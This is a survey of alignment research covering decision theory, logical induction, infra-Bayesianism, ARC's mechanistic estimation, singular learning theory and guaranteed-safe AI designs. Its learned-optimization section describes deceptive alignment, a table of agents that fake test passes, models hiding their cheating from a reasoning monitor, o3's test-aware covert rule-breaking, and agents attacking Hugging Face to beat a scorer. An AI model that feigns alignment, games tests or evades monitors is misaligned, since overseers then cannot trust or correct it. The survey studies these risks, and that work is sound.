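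Researchers study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows it acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it learned anything about its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Once the agent has seen heads, it can only lose by paying. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the updateless agent pays. Because it already acts as it would have committed to, it seems to have no reason to modify itself.

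In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Demski and colleagues show that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its results depend only on how it behaves. They do not find this result very satisfying, because the agent makes every decision at the start and never has to trust anyone. They want an agent to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict.

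In the other version, the agent chooses each response when it needs it. This can go wrong when its decisions have to fit together. Suppose the agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of the first choice at the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to choose red, it will choose red too. Demski and colleagues need several assumptions to rule out such traps and prove that this agent does not prefer to modify itself:

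- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation.
- Being forced into a response by a self-modification is worth exactly as much as choosing it freely.
- The agent knows that its later actions will follow the same decision rule, though not which actions they will be.
- Its later choices fit together with its earlier ones.
- Its estimate of how well its later choice will turn out is at least as high as it would be if it knew what the choice was.

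They compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call the theorem's restrictions on self-modification severe and describe all their results as mathematical sketches. A follow-up, Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent's estimate be wrong by some amount and shows that the error carries over to the conclusion without growing. If the estimate is wrong by 0.01, the agent might prefer a self-modification by up to 0.01. For this preference to disappear, the error would have to shrink towards zero as the agent learns.

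Engineers who build self-modifying systems have found a less ambitious way to limit the danger. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an agent that can change only a small add-on to a fixed base model and the software around that model. The agent adopts a change only if it passes a statistical test that counts against a fixed budget for errors. These tests can only select among behaviours that the base model already produces, so they do not address a successor that can do things its predecessor could not.

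### A market in mathematical statements

An agent that reasons about its successor has to estimate the results of calculations it has not carried out, and ordinary probability theory gives it no way to do this. Under that theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because every statement implies every true mathematical statement. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated it.

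*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that can be uncertain about whether a mathematical statement is true. Its probabilities are treated as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Each day, a slow process publishes more proved theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices at which anyone can buy or sell.

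Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If a proof appears on the tenth day, the trader has risked no more than $5, and from then on gains 50 cents a day. Garrabrant and colleagues say that this trader exploits the market. To define exploitation in general, they value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that the theorems published so far have not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit.

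The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices. A trader is efficient if it works out its strategy for day *n* in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

Traders also have to adjust their trades gradually as prices change. Suppose a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader should buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, they would trade at every price. Because they have to switch gradually, there is some price in between at which they do neither. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to construct a logical inductor. Their algorithm gradually adds every efficient trader to a single trading firm, with a limit on what each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the firm can make at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, which adds up to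 no more than $1 over all time.

Several properties follow from this criterion. The price of every statement eventually settles, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices are consistent with one another and with everything the axioms prove. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to give them high probabilities promptly, even if their proofs are extremely long. If nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, the reasoner learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

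The result that matters most for goal pursuit is that the reasoner learns to trust its later beliefs. Roughly speaking, when asked how likely a statement is, given that it will later consider the statement more than 95% likely, it learns to answer "at least 95%". It can do this without knowing what its later beliefs will be and without running into Löb's theorem. An agent needs more than this to approve a successor, because the result covers beliefs but not actions.

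Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and does not choose what to think about. The guarantees also put few limits on its beliefs on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so its beliefs could be nonsense for the first million days. No faster version can fully avoid this, because no program can calculate, for every theorem and every price below $1, a day after which the theorem stays above that price. If a program could, we could find out whether any statement was a theorem by looking for a proof while watching for its price to miss one of these deadlines. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a statement that the axioms do not prove settles below $1. But logicians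 have shown that no program can decide which statements are theorems of a rich enough set of axioms.

This weakness particularly affects the updateless agent, because it acts on the commitments its earliest self would have made. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. They have proposed extra conditions on its beliefs that might solve this, but describe the ideas as preliminary.

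### Bounds on how much an agent can lose

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a small group called the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), has a research programme that begins with how well agents perform. Shallow Review's *Theory* describes the programme's aim as a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems and specifies what it means for two agents to be aligned. Kosoy calls the programme the learning-theoretic agenda because it builds on learning theory, the branch of computer science concerned with proving how quickly a program can learn.

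The central quantity is regret, the difference between what an agent gets and what it could have got if it had known its environment from the start. Suppose each choice is worth at most 1, and a theorem limits an agent's total regret after *T* choices to √*T*. After 10,000 choices, the agent has lost at most 100, or 1% of the maximum possible 10,000. A logical inductor has no such bound for any finite time.

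Some environments make a useful bound impossible. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a newer introduction to part of the programme, discusses traps, which are mistakes that an agent cannot undo. For example, one door might lead to a large reward while another locks behind the agent forever. If nothing outside shows which is which, no agent can learn the answer safely. A theorem about learning therefore has to assume that there are no traps, or that the agent has another source of information about them, such as a person's advice. The theory-first argument involves the same difficulty with testing, when a single failure could be irreversible.

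Most bounds also assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. An embedded agent usually cannot meet this condition, because the world is too big for its hypotheses to describe in full. Suppose it watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. After 1,000 tosses, 20 more heads than tails would be unremarkable, but the agent would then favour the second hypothesis by about a million to one. Both hypotheses are false, and after more tosses it might be just as sure of the first.

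Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. It is a framework for reinforcement learning when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses, as Kosoy explained in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe some features of the world exactly and leave others open. The agent works out each policy's lowest expected value under any distribution in the set, and chooses the policy for which this is highest.

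An example that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 shows the difference. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $90.

| Bet | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $30 | $30 |
| Black | $0 | $60 |
| Black or yellow | $60 | $60 |
| Red or yellow | $30 | $90 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, since yellow wins in either case. An agent that compares worst cases makes both choices, because the worst case is $30 for red and $0 for black, and $60 for "black or yellow" and $30 for "red or yellow".

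The agent could also toss a fair coin and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails. This is worth $30 whatever the proportions are, because fewer balls of one colour means more of the other. Acting at random can therefore protect the agent against what it doesn't know, as long as whoever filled the urn could not predict the coin.

Sets of distributions are most useful when the world keeps changing in ways the agent cannot model. Suppose somebody secretly replaces the 60 balls before every draw, choosing the colours by a rule too complicated for the agent to represent. A Bayesian agent that assumes the proportions are fixed might see a long run of black balls, become confident and lose heavily when the yellow ones appear. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a true but incomplete hypothesis, which specifies that a third of the balls are red and assumes nothing about the other colours. The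 agent can then rely on the $30 and $60 bets without understanding the rule.

This caution can make the agent miss better bets. If the 60 balls were always black, it would keep taking bets on red worth $30 when bets on black were worth $60. It can avoid some of this loss by also considering narrower hypotheses, such as that the proportions never change, and learning which ones hold. But the strength of the guarantee depends on the hypotheses. If the true one is so broad that it allows a disaster whatever the agent does, every policy has the same terrible worst case, and the method gives no reason to choose one over another.

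A recent experiment implemented the theory in a working agent. According to ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research papers, the agent had lower worst-case regret than ordinary reinforcement learning agents in an environment with unknown probabilities like those of the urn. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. These small test problems do not show whether the method could work at the scale of a language model.

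The wider programme is active but small. Kosoy announced two papers in 2025, one on infra-Bayesian methods for deciding how much to explore and one on learning to make predictions when several outcomes may be possible. The notation is still changing, and *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* now carries a warning that it is out of date. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an appeal for money to hire a third researcher, had raised nothing. In it, Kosoy says the theory will ultimately make it possible to prove that alignment protocols work under clear assumptions. In early 2026 Shallow Review listed six papers for the programme, as well as four on tiling agents and ten on agent foundations more generally. Work on trust between agents also continues in the autumn 2026 theory track of MATS, a ten-week research fellowship, where Demski's students ask when one learning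 process with limited resources should come to trust another.

### Whether real systems will resemble ideal agents

All of this work assumes that people can learn something about the systems they build by studying ideal reasoning. In September 2018 the researcher Richard Ngo called the attitude behind it "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, on Issa Rice's wiki, gives Ngo's description of it as a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like fitness. Momentum has an exact definition that applies to every moving object, while an organism's fitness depends on many details of its body and surroundings. If intelligence is like fitness, a capable AI system may be a large collection of useful habits, and people may learn very little about it from theorems about ideal agents.

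According to the wiki, people then disagreed about what the dispute was. Ngo later restated the central question as how much we can learn from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence about the systems whose behaviour worries us. Someone could believe that perfect reasoning has an elegant theory and still expect the first dangerous systems to be far from perfect.

Demski and Garrabrant reply that a model can explain something about the programs people run even if nobody would ever run the model itself, much as Beth argues about her ideal cannon in Yudkowsky's dialogue. Similarly, nobody expects a real machine to be unable to choose between $5 and $10, but the example matters because people make this choice easily and nobody can say exactly how. This suggests that the standard account of decisions is missing something.

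This reply justifies studying simple models, but it does not show that these particular models have the right features. Demski and Garrabrant concede that the features that make a model impossible to run can also make it too unlike what it is meant to explain. They make this complaint about AIXI, which they think avoids the problems of an embedded agent instead of solving them approximately. A critic can say the same of an agent that proves theorems before it acts, since no developer has built a leading AI system that way. Language models do not run into the Löbian obstacle, because nobody requires them to prove anything about their successors.

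Even if the comparison with fitness holds, a theory of agents could be useful without describing how any particular system thinks. Biologists have no simple formula for what makes an organism fit, but they can prove useful things about how a trait spreads once they know how much advantage it gives. In a large population, for example, a new mutation that increases the number of surviving offspring by 1% has only about a 2% chance of eventually spreading to everyone. Kosoy's bounds similarly limit how much an agent loses without specifying how it stores its hypotheses.

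Ngo now says he holds a view very close to the one he was criticising. But before applying even a correct theory to a trained network, researchers would have to examine the network to show that the theory's assumptions hold.

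## Predicting what a trained network will pursue

To apply a theory of agents to a real system, somebody first has to find out what that system is trying to do. Developers choose the reward function but not the learned goal, which is the goal the trained network in fact pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how the two can differ even when the reward is right. Training searches for networks that score well, and a network may score well by itself searching for actions that lead to a certain result and taking them. That result only has to go together with high scores during training.

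Suppose developers reward a network for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit in the training mazes is red. A network that looks for exits and a network that looks for red things would both earn the maximum reward. Training adjusts a network according to its reward, so it would not turn one into the other. In a maze with a blue exit and a red wall, however, the first network would go to the exit and the second to the wall. The reward function was correct in every training maze, so even designers who had solved value specification could end up with the wrong network.

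Adding blue exits to the training mazes would fix this fault, but it would not help with what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. A network may behave well in training on purpose if its goal extends into the future and it predicts that a bad score will change that goal and that training will end. Suppose its goal is to reach red things, and it expects 100 more training mazes followed by 10,000 mazes in use, all with blue exits and red walls. If it heads for the walls now, it will reach a few before training changes its goal. If it heads for the exits until training ends, it will miss the walls in 100 mazes but can then reach them in the other 10,000.

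### Three systems with the same training record

An agent that repairs software and gets its score from automatic tests and a reviewer might have the goal of making the software work or of getting a high score. Or it might have a different goal and behave well so that the company will deploy it.

| Situation | Wants working software | Wants a high score | Wants to be deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work scores best | Repairs it | Repairs it | Repairs it |
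| It could fake a pass, but the reviewer would notice | Repairs it | Repairs it | Repairs it |
| It could fake a pass, and nobody would notice | Repairs it | Fakes the pass | Does whatever makes deployment likelier |
| In use, with no score and no retraining | Repairs it | Hard to predict | Pursues its own goal |

Developers can only penalise cheating they notice. In the first two rows, all three systems do the same thing and get the same score, so training favours none of them. In the third row, if faking a pass is easier than repairing the software, training favours the system that pursues a high score over the one that pursues working software.

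Christiano thinks that current systems are obsessively focused on their immediate task and would take over only if doing so helped them complete it. He worries more about a system with goals beyond its task, partly because it might look better behaved. It would do whatever made it seem aligned in every test. If training happened to drift towards such a system, its good behaviour would earn higher scores and reinforce the drift.

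Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that penalising a model for revealing an intention to cheat can hide the intention without removing it. They trained a model on programming tasks while a second model read its written reasoning and penalised it for planning to cheat. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model stopped writing down its intention but still cheated at a significant rate.

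Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the model often recognised that it was being tested, and this awareness made it break fewer rules. They could not rule out that the awareness explained part of the improvement.

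The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 resemble the system that pursues a high score, since most of those METR examined were trying to get past a scorer. ExploitGym was an evaluation, so they pursued a score even where it may not have affected their training. In his 2026 lectures, Christiano describes the attack as following almost the same course as an attempted takeover. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take full control. None of this evidence identifies a learned goal with certainty, because a model that mostly aims to do good work, but has picked up a habit of cheating under pressure, could behave the same way.

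### ARC's plan

Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes its plan in three steps: find mechanistic explanations of how powerful networks behave during training, use them to predict how a given network will behave elsewhere, and use those predictions to define a better loss function. A loss function is the quantity that training is designed to reduce, so it works like a reward function with the sign reversed.

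ARC's *Competing with sampling*, written in 2025, describes how the explanations would be used. Developers first build a detector that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. A program then searches for kinds of input that are likely to produce catastrophic outputs, while training adjusts the model to make such outputs less likely. This requires an estimate of how often the model fails. If the failure rate falls from one in a billion to one in a trillion, a developer who tries a million inputs will probably see no failures either way, so the test gives training no signal. An estimate based on the network's structure could reflect the improvement.

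Such an explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm could use it to make predictions. Most other research on the insides of networks aims for a partial explanation that a person can follow.

Suppose a circuit fires only if 30 independent fair bits are all 1. Its chance of firing is 2⁻³⁰, so somebody who ran it on random inputs would need about a billion runs on average to see it fire once. Somebody who knew its structure could calculate that chance by multiplying 30 halves together. But if the bits were all copies of one coin toss, the circuit would fire half the time, and the multiplication would be wrong by a factor of more than 500 million. A useful explanation of a network therefore has to include how its parts depend on each other.

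A mechanistic estimate is worked out from a program's structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. For example, suppose a rough analysis suggests that a program with *n*-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but it outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs somebody tries. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the tested inputs and keeps the estimated average of 0 for the rest until there is a reason to change it. This looks overly cautious for an ordinary program, but it makes more sense for a network that might behave well on exactly the sort of inputs that people test.

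### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. Let M be a network architecture with adjustable values θ. The network takes two random strings of bits, a context *c* and an input *x*, and returns a number M_θ(*c*, *x*). The task is to estimate the average output over *x* for a given *c*.

The matching sampling principle claims that for every M there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

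- G(θ, π, *c*, ε) takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times;
- its average squared error satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[M_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(*c*, *x*))];
- G is mechanistic.

E and Var are the average and variance over the variable in the subscript. The right-hand side of the inequality is the squared error expected from averaging 1/ε² random runs. With ε = 0.01, for instance, the estimator gets about as much time as 10,000 runs take. If the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the estimator's typical error must be no more than 0.005.

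The context prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer, as it could if the estimator only had to answer one question. An explanation of this length can't hold the answers for every possible context, so it must describe something about how the network works.

The principle requires only that the estimator match sampling, because some details have no structure to exploit. Suppose a program depends on the first 10 bits of its input, and its outputs on the 1,024 possible combinations look random. An explanation can show that the other bits don't matter, but the estimator still has to try the combinations. If it has time for only 512, it will do only slightly better than sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have far more structure.

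A developer can't use an explanation that nobody can find, so ARC has a "train and explain" version, in which every training procedure has a matching procedure that builds the explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time. If building the explanation took as long as the training, the developer would need about twice as much computing time.

### Two bets

ARC's plan depends on the claim that every computational regularity has a good explanation. Christiano bases this on experience in mathematics and physics. When people have noticed a surprising pattern, such as simulated billiard balls gathering on one side of a table or a search program succeeding far more often than expected, they have eventually understood why in essentially every case. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a belief of this kind the "no coincidence principle". The explanations need not be proofs. For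 example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, but a simple argument that treats primes as if they were scattered at random predicts it, and ARC would count that argument as an explanation.

Trained networks are so far an exception. Researchers can measure how many random problems from a simple family a language model solves, but they cannot predict the figure by analysing the network. Christiano thinks it very likely that networks differ from other computations only in being more complex.

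The riskier assumption is that finding an explanation takes little more effort than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of patterns by hand and reliably explained them the same way. Training now discovers much more complicated behaviours automatically, and ARC hopes that a similar automatic search can explain them. Christiano puts the chance of this below 50%. The history of mathematics offers only limited encouragement, since it mostly concerns patterns simple enough for people to notice.

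Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network were scrambled this way, nobody could find an explanation in its weights, even if one existed. ARC therefore wants to watch the whole training process and record structure as it appears. A 2026 overview by one of its researchers gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system whose entire network could in principle be reconstructed from the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed, however tangled its weights look. But the researcher concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of turning such structure into advice for an estimator.

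### Results on random and tiny networks

ARC's earlier experiments estimated how often small language models produce rare outputs. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, methods that used the network's internals beat naive sampling but not methods that search for inputs that produce the rare output. ARC then moved to simpler problems where it could prove more. By late 2025 it had methods that competed with sampling for estimating how often a random point satisfies a list of random linear conditions, and for a few related problems about random formulas and matrices.

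It next turned to random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and applies a fixed rule to the results, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms for doing this, with proofs and experiments. The method passes a statistical summary through the network one layer at a time. The summary is made up of cumulants, which include each neuron's average, its variance, how pairs of neurons vary together, and similar measures for larger groups. In a wide random network, the measures for large groups tend to be small, so the method can leave them out.

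Training can make those measures important. ARC did not expect cumulants to be enough even for a network with one very wide hidden layer when only the last set of weights is trained. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on that case, but no full solution.

AlgZoo, which ARC released in early 2026, shows that even tiny trained networks are hard to understand. It is a collection of networks that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. They have between 8 and 1,408 adjustable values, while the largest language models have trillions. The largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 values. ARC also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432, but failed.

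ARC has also opened the problem of random MLPs to outsiders through its White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it runs with the company AIcrowd. Contestants receive the weights of such networks and must estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer, using a fixed amount of computation. They may use any method, including sampling. ARC said at the launch that its own methods break down as networks get deeper, but that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

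The early rounds gave mixed support for this. In the warm-up, on networks 256 neurons wide and 8 layers deep, the leading entries seemed to be variants of ARC's cumulant method combined with small trained networks. The organisers raised the depth to 32 layers for Phase 1, where the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For Phase 2, they changed the networks to 1,024 wide and 16 deep so that cumulant methods could compete better. Phase 2 had a deadline of 17 October 2026 and $100,000 in prizes.

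*A technique census of Phase 1*, a digest that one participant compiled with a language model's help, reports how ARC's method loses its advantage over sampling in deeper networks. In one team's tests, the version using cumulants for groups of up to three neurons had a 46-fold advantage at 4 layers, but only an unstable 1.3-fold advantage at 32. Small errors in the estimated averages pass from each layer to the next and add up. A version that tracked groups of four ran out of memory. These figures come from contestants rather than ARC, and the teams at the top of the public leaderboard had published nothing about their methods. Those teams' errors were so small that they approached the noise in the reference answers. AIcrowd explains that the final ranking uses networks contestants have not seen. An entry that had only fitted the public networks should therefore drop in the ranking.

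The mechanistic method did worse than sampling at 32 layers, so ARC lacks a reliable method for deep networks with random weights, which have no learned goals. This result does not refute the matching sampling principle, since a better mechanistic method may exist. ARC started with random networks because a trained network still contains all the disorder of a random one, with further structure on top.

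### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans. His posts on the obstacles, which ARC lists on its site, begin with the problem that some facts have no deeper explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words often appear together in its training text, and nobody could derive that pattern by analysing the network. Researchers explaining a model must therefore accept some patterns without explanation. But if they also accept without explanation that the model behaves nicely whenever people ask it to, they will miss a model that behaves nicely only for now.

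He also asks what an explanation of limited size would leave out. Ordinary training is good at selecting which facts to store in a network because it only has to improve predictions. But scheming may contribute nothing to a model's performance in training, so an explanation that focuses on performance could omit it. Nobody knows how to make the search for explanations cover scheming without also covering countless irrelevant details.

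A further difficulty arises when a system delegates its work. If an AI guarding a diamond in a vault builds a second AI to help, the diamond stays safe partly because the second AI does what it was told, which is the kind of assumption people wanted to check.

Christiano, replying after his return to ARC, conceded that in 2025 the centre had no clear view on several of these points and expected to treat some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as brute patterns. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational setting. It should be able to predict how much losing a queen reduces a program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out games. ARC no longer has to choose which questions matter, because the explanation describes the network's structure as a whole. The estimator calculates unstructured details when there is time.

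ARC allows only facts about the outside world to be taken as given, and it prefers simple ones, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner that prefers simple facts would not adopt it. ARC would try to give an aligned AI good methods for aligning the systems it builds, as it does for human researchers, but Christiano does not promise that the AI would succeed.

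These replies make the plan easier to test but also more ambitious. They commit ARC to explaining every pattern, not just some, and AlgZoo suggests that ARC is still far from doing this. The separation between facts about the world and facts about the network is still untested. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond to Christiano in detail.

### Singular learning theory

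Singular learning theory approaches learned goals from another direction, by asking which networks training tends to select. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. For an idealised learner that weighs all possible settings by Bayes' rule, the most probable region of settings is roughly the one with the lowest value of

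*n* × L + λ × log *n*,

where *n* is the number of training examples, L is the average loss per example, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures complexity. The coefficient is low when a large share of the nearby settings do the job almost equally well.

The formula can favour one goal over another even when both fit the training data equally well. Suppose that wanting a high score and wanting the intended outcome give equal losses but have coefficients of 100 and 110 respectively. After a million examples, the formula favours the first by a factor of about 10⁶⁰. So if the wrong goal is simpler, more data of the same kind make it more likely. Developers would need data on which the two goals lead to different losses. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that alignment depends on understanding how training data shape a network's internal structure,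 and through it the network's behaviour in new situations.

Real training follows a path through possible settings rather than weighing them all, so the formula may not predict where it ends up. Nobody knows the coefficients of actual goals either. Developers could eventually use the theory to predict which kinds of network to expect, whereas ARC wants to examine the particular network a developer has.

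### Which behaviour to reward

Neither approach settles what a system ought to do. Even a perfect estimate of how often a model causes a catastrophe depends on a detector to decide what counts as one, and a model cleverer than the detector could fool it. ARC hopes to notice when a good result was produced in an abnormal way, an idea from its work on eliciting latent knowledge. In the 2026 overview, the ARC researcher admits that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture.

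He also calls the choice of what to align a system to the most neglected part of the agenda. He finds a modest form of indirect normativity most plausible. The system would help its user stay safe and learn about the world, and would leave hard questions to the person the user later becomes. It would also have to avoid influencing the user into approving of its actions. He suspects that ARC's tools could train a model to do this if they work at all, but says that nobody will be able to test this for years. If the tools did work, value specification would still be unfinished, but developers could check whether a network pursues the goal they chose.

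Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to explain models trained on real-world data, automatically and efficiently, and to use the explanations to make predictions that sampling could not provide. He guesses that ARC's work over the next few years would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

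## Designs meant to carry a safety guarantee

ARC hopes to explain whatever network training produces. Other researchers would leave the network unexplained and surround it with components that people can check. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such designs. Each has three parts besides the AI system itself:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
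- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or at least limits the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI system designs DNA sequences for a laboratory machine to make. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification bans sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a poison. The machine makes a sequence only if the verifier shows that the risk is below a set limit. The AI system can be as hard to interpret as any current network, and it can write the proofs itself. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one. People therefore have to trust only that short program, the specification and the world model.

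Dalrymple and colleagues also think that tests alone are not enough, and they use bridges to show how much theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

### What a proof about a model says

A proof of this kind shows that the system will meet its specification in any world that behaves as the model describes. For the DNA machine, it can establish that the machine will never make a sequence the model classifies as dangerous, but not that the model classifies every sequence correctly. Even a complete theory of physics would not guarantee correct classification, because whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from observation.

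Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, and the proof covers *n* steps, the specification holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a flawless proof covering 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only 37% if ε is one in 1,000, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

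The least trustworthy world model is a simulator learned by a neural network that nobody can inspect. A model that spells out causes and effects deserves more trust because experts can audit it, and the most ambitious models would come with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics without contradicting them. People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing each person a whole set of possible behaviours and requiring a proof that covers all of them, much as an infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worst case. The set must be large enough to include whatever people actually do, but if it is too large, the verifier may be unable to approve anything useful.

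One objection is that the world is too complicated for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must itself predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But this shows only that an accurate model can exist, perhaps inside a network that nobody understands, and the guarantee requires a model that people have good reason to trust. A more practical answer is to keep comparing the model's predictions with what happens and to hand control to a simpler backup controller if they disagree. The backup is needed because just switching the controller off can be dangerous, for example in a moving car.

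### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad", led a programme to build such systems at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives its budget as £59 million. In May 2026 the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, published a programme thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and thereby to help build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

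The work had three areas. One team would create a language and platform for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs, another would adapt machine learning to use them, and a third would apply the results. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that it probably would not have selected any team, because he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without a dedicated effort. The £18 million set aside for machine learning went to the language and platform instead.

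Ammann also thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to produce verified software, hardware and control systems, starting with cybersecurity. This is a large change from supplying the conditions for releasing powerful AI, as some may have hoped it would. A proof that an operating system has no exploitable bugs is useful whatever goals an AI system has, but it doesn't show what those goals are. Ammann lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, so its plans partly depend on other people's alignment methods.

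Her thesis presents the toolkit and the verified applications as goals, and reports no finished example of either. Its main evidence that the approach can work is an earlier American military programme, in which verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware correct. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further funding round opened in September 2026, and ARIA plans to tell applicants the result on 30 November. The ARIA programme ends in late 2027.

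### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero to build a different kind of safe system. His Scientist AI, which he and colleagues proposed in 2025, would predict what happens in the world without having goals of its own. It could predict that a thief will lie without having a reason to lie itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematical case for this design.

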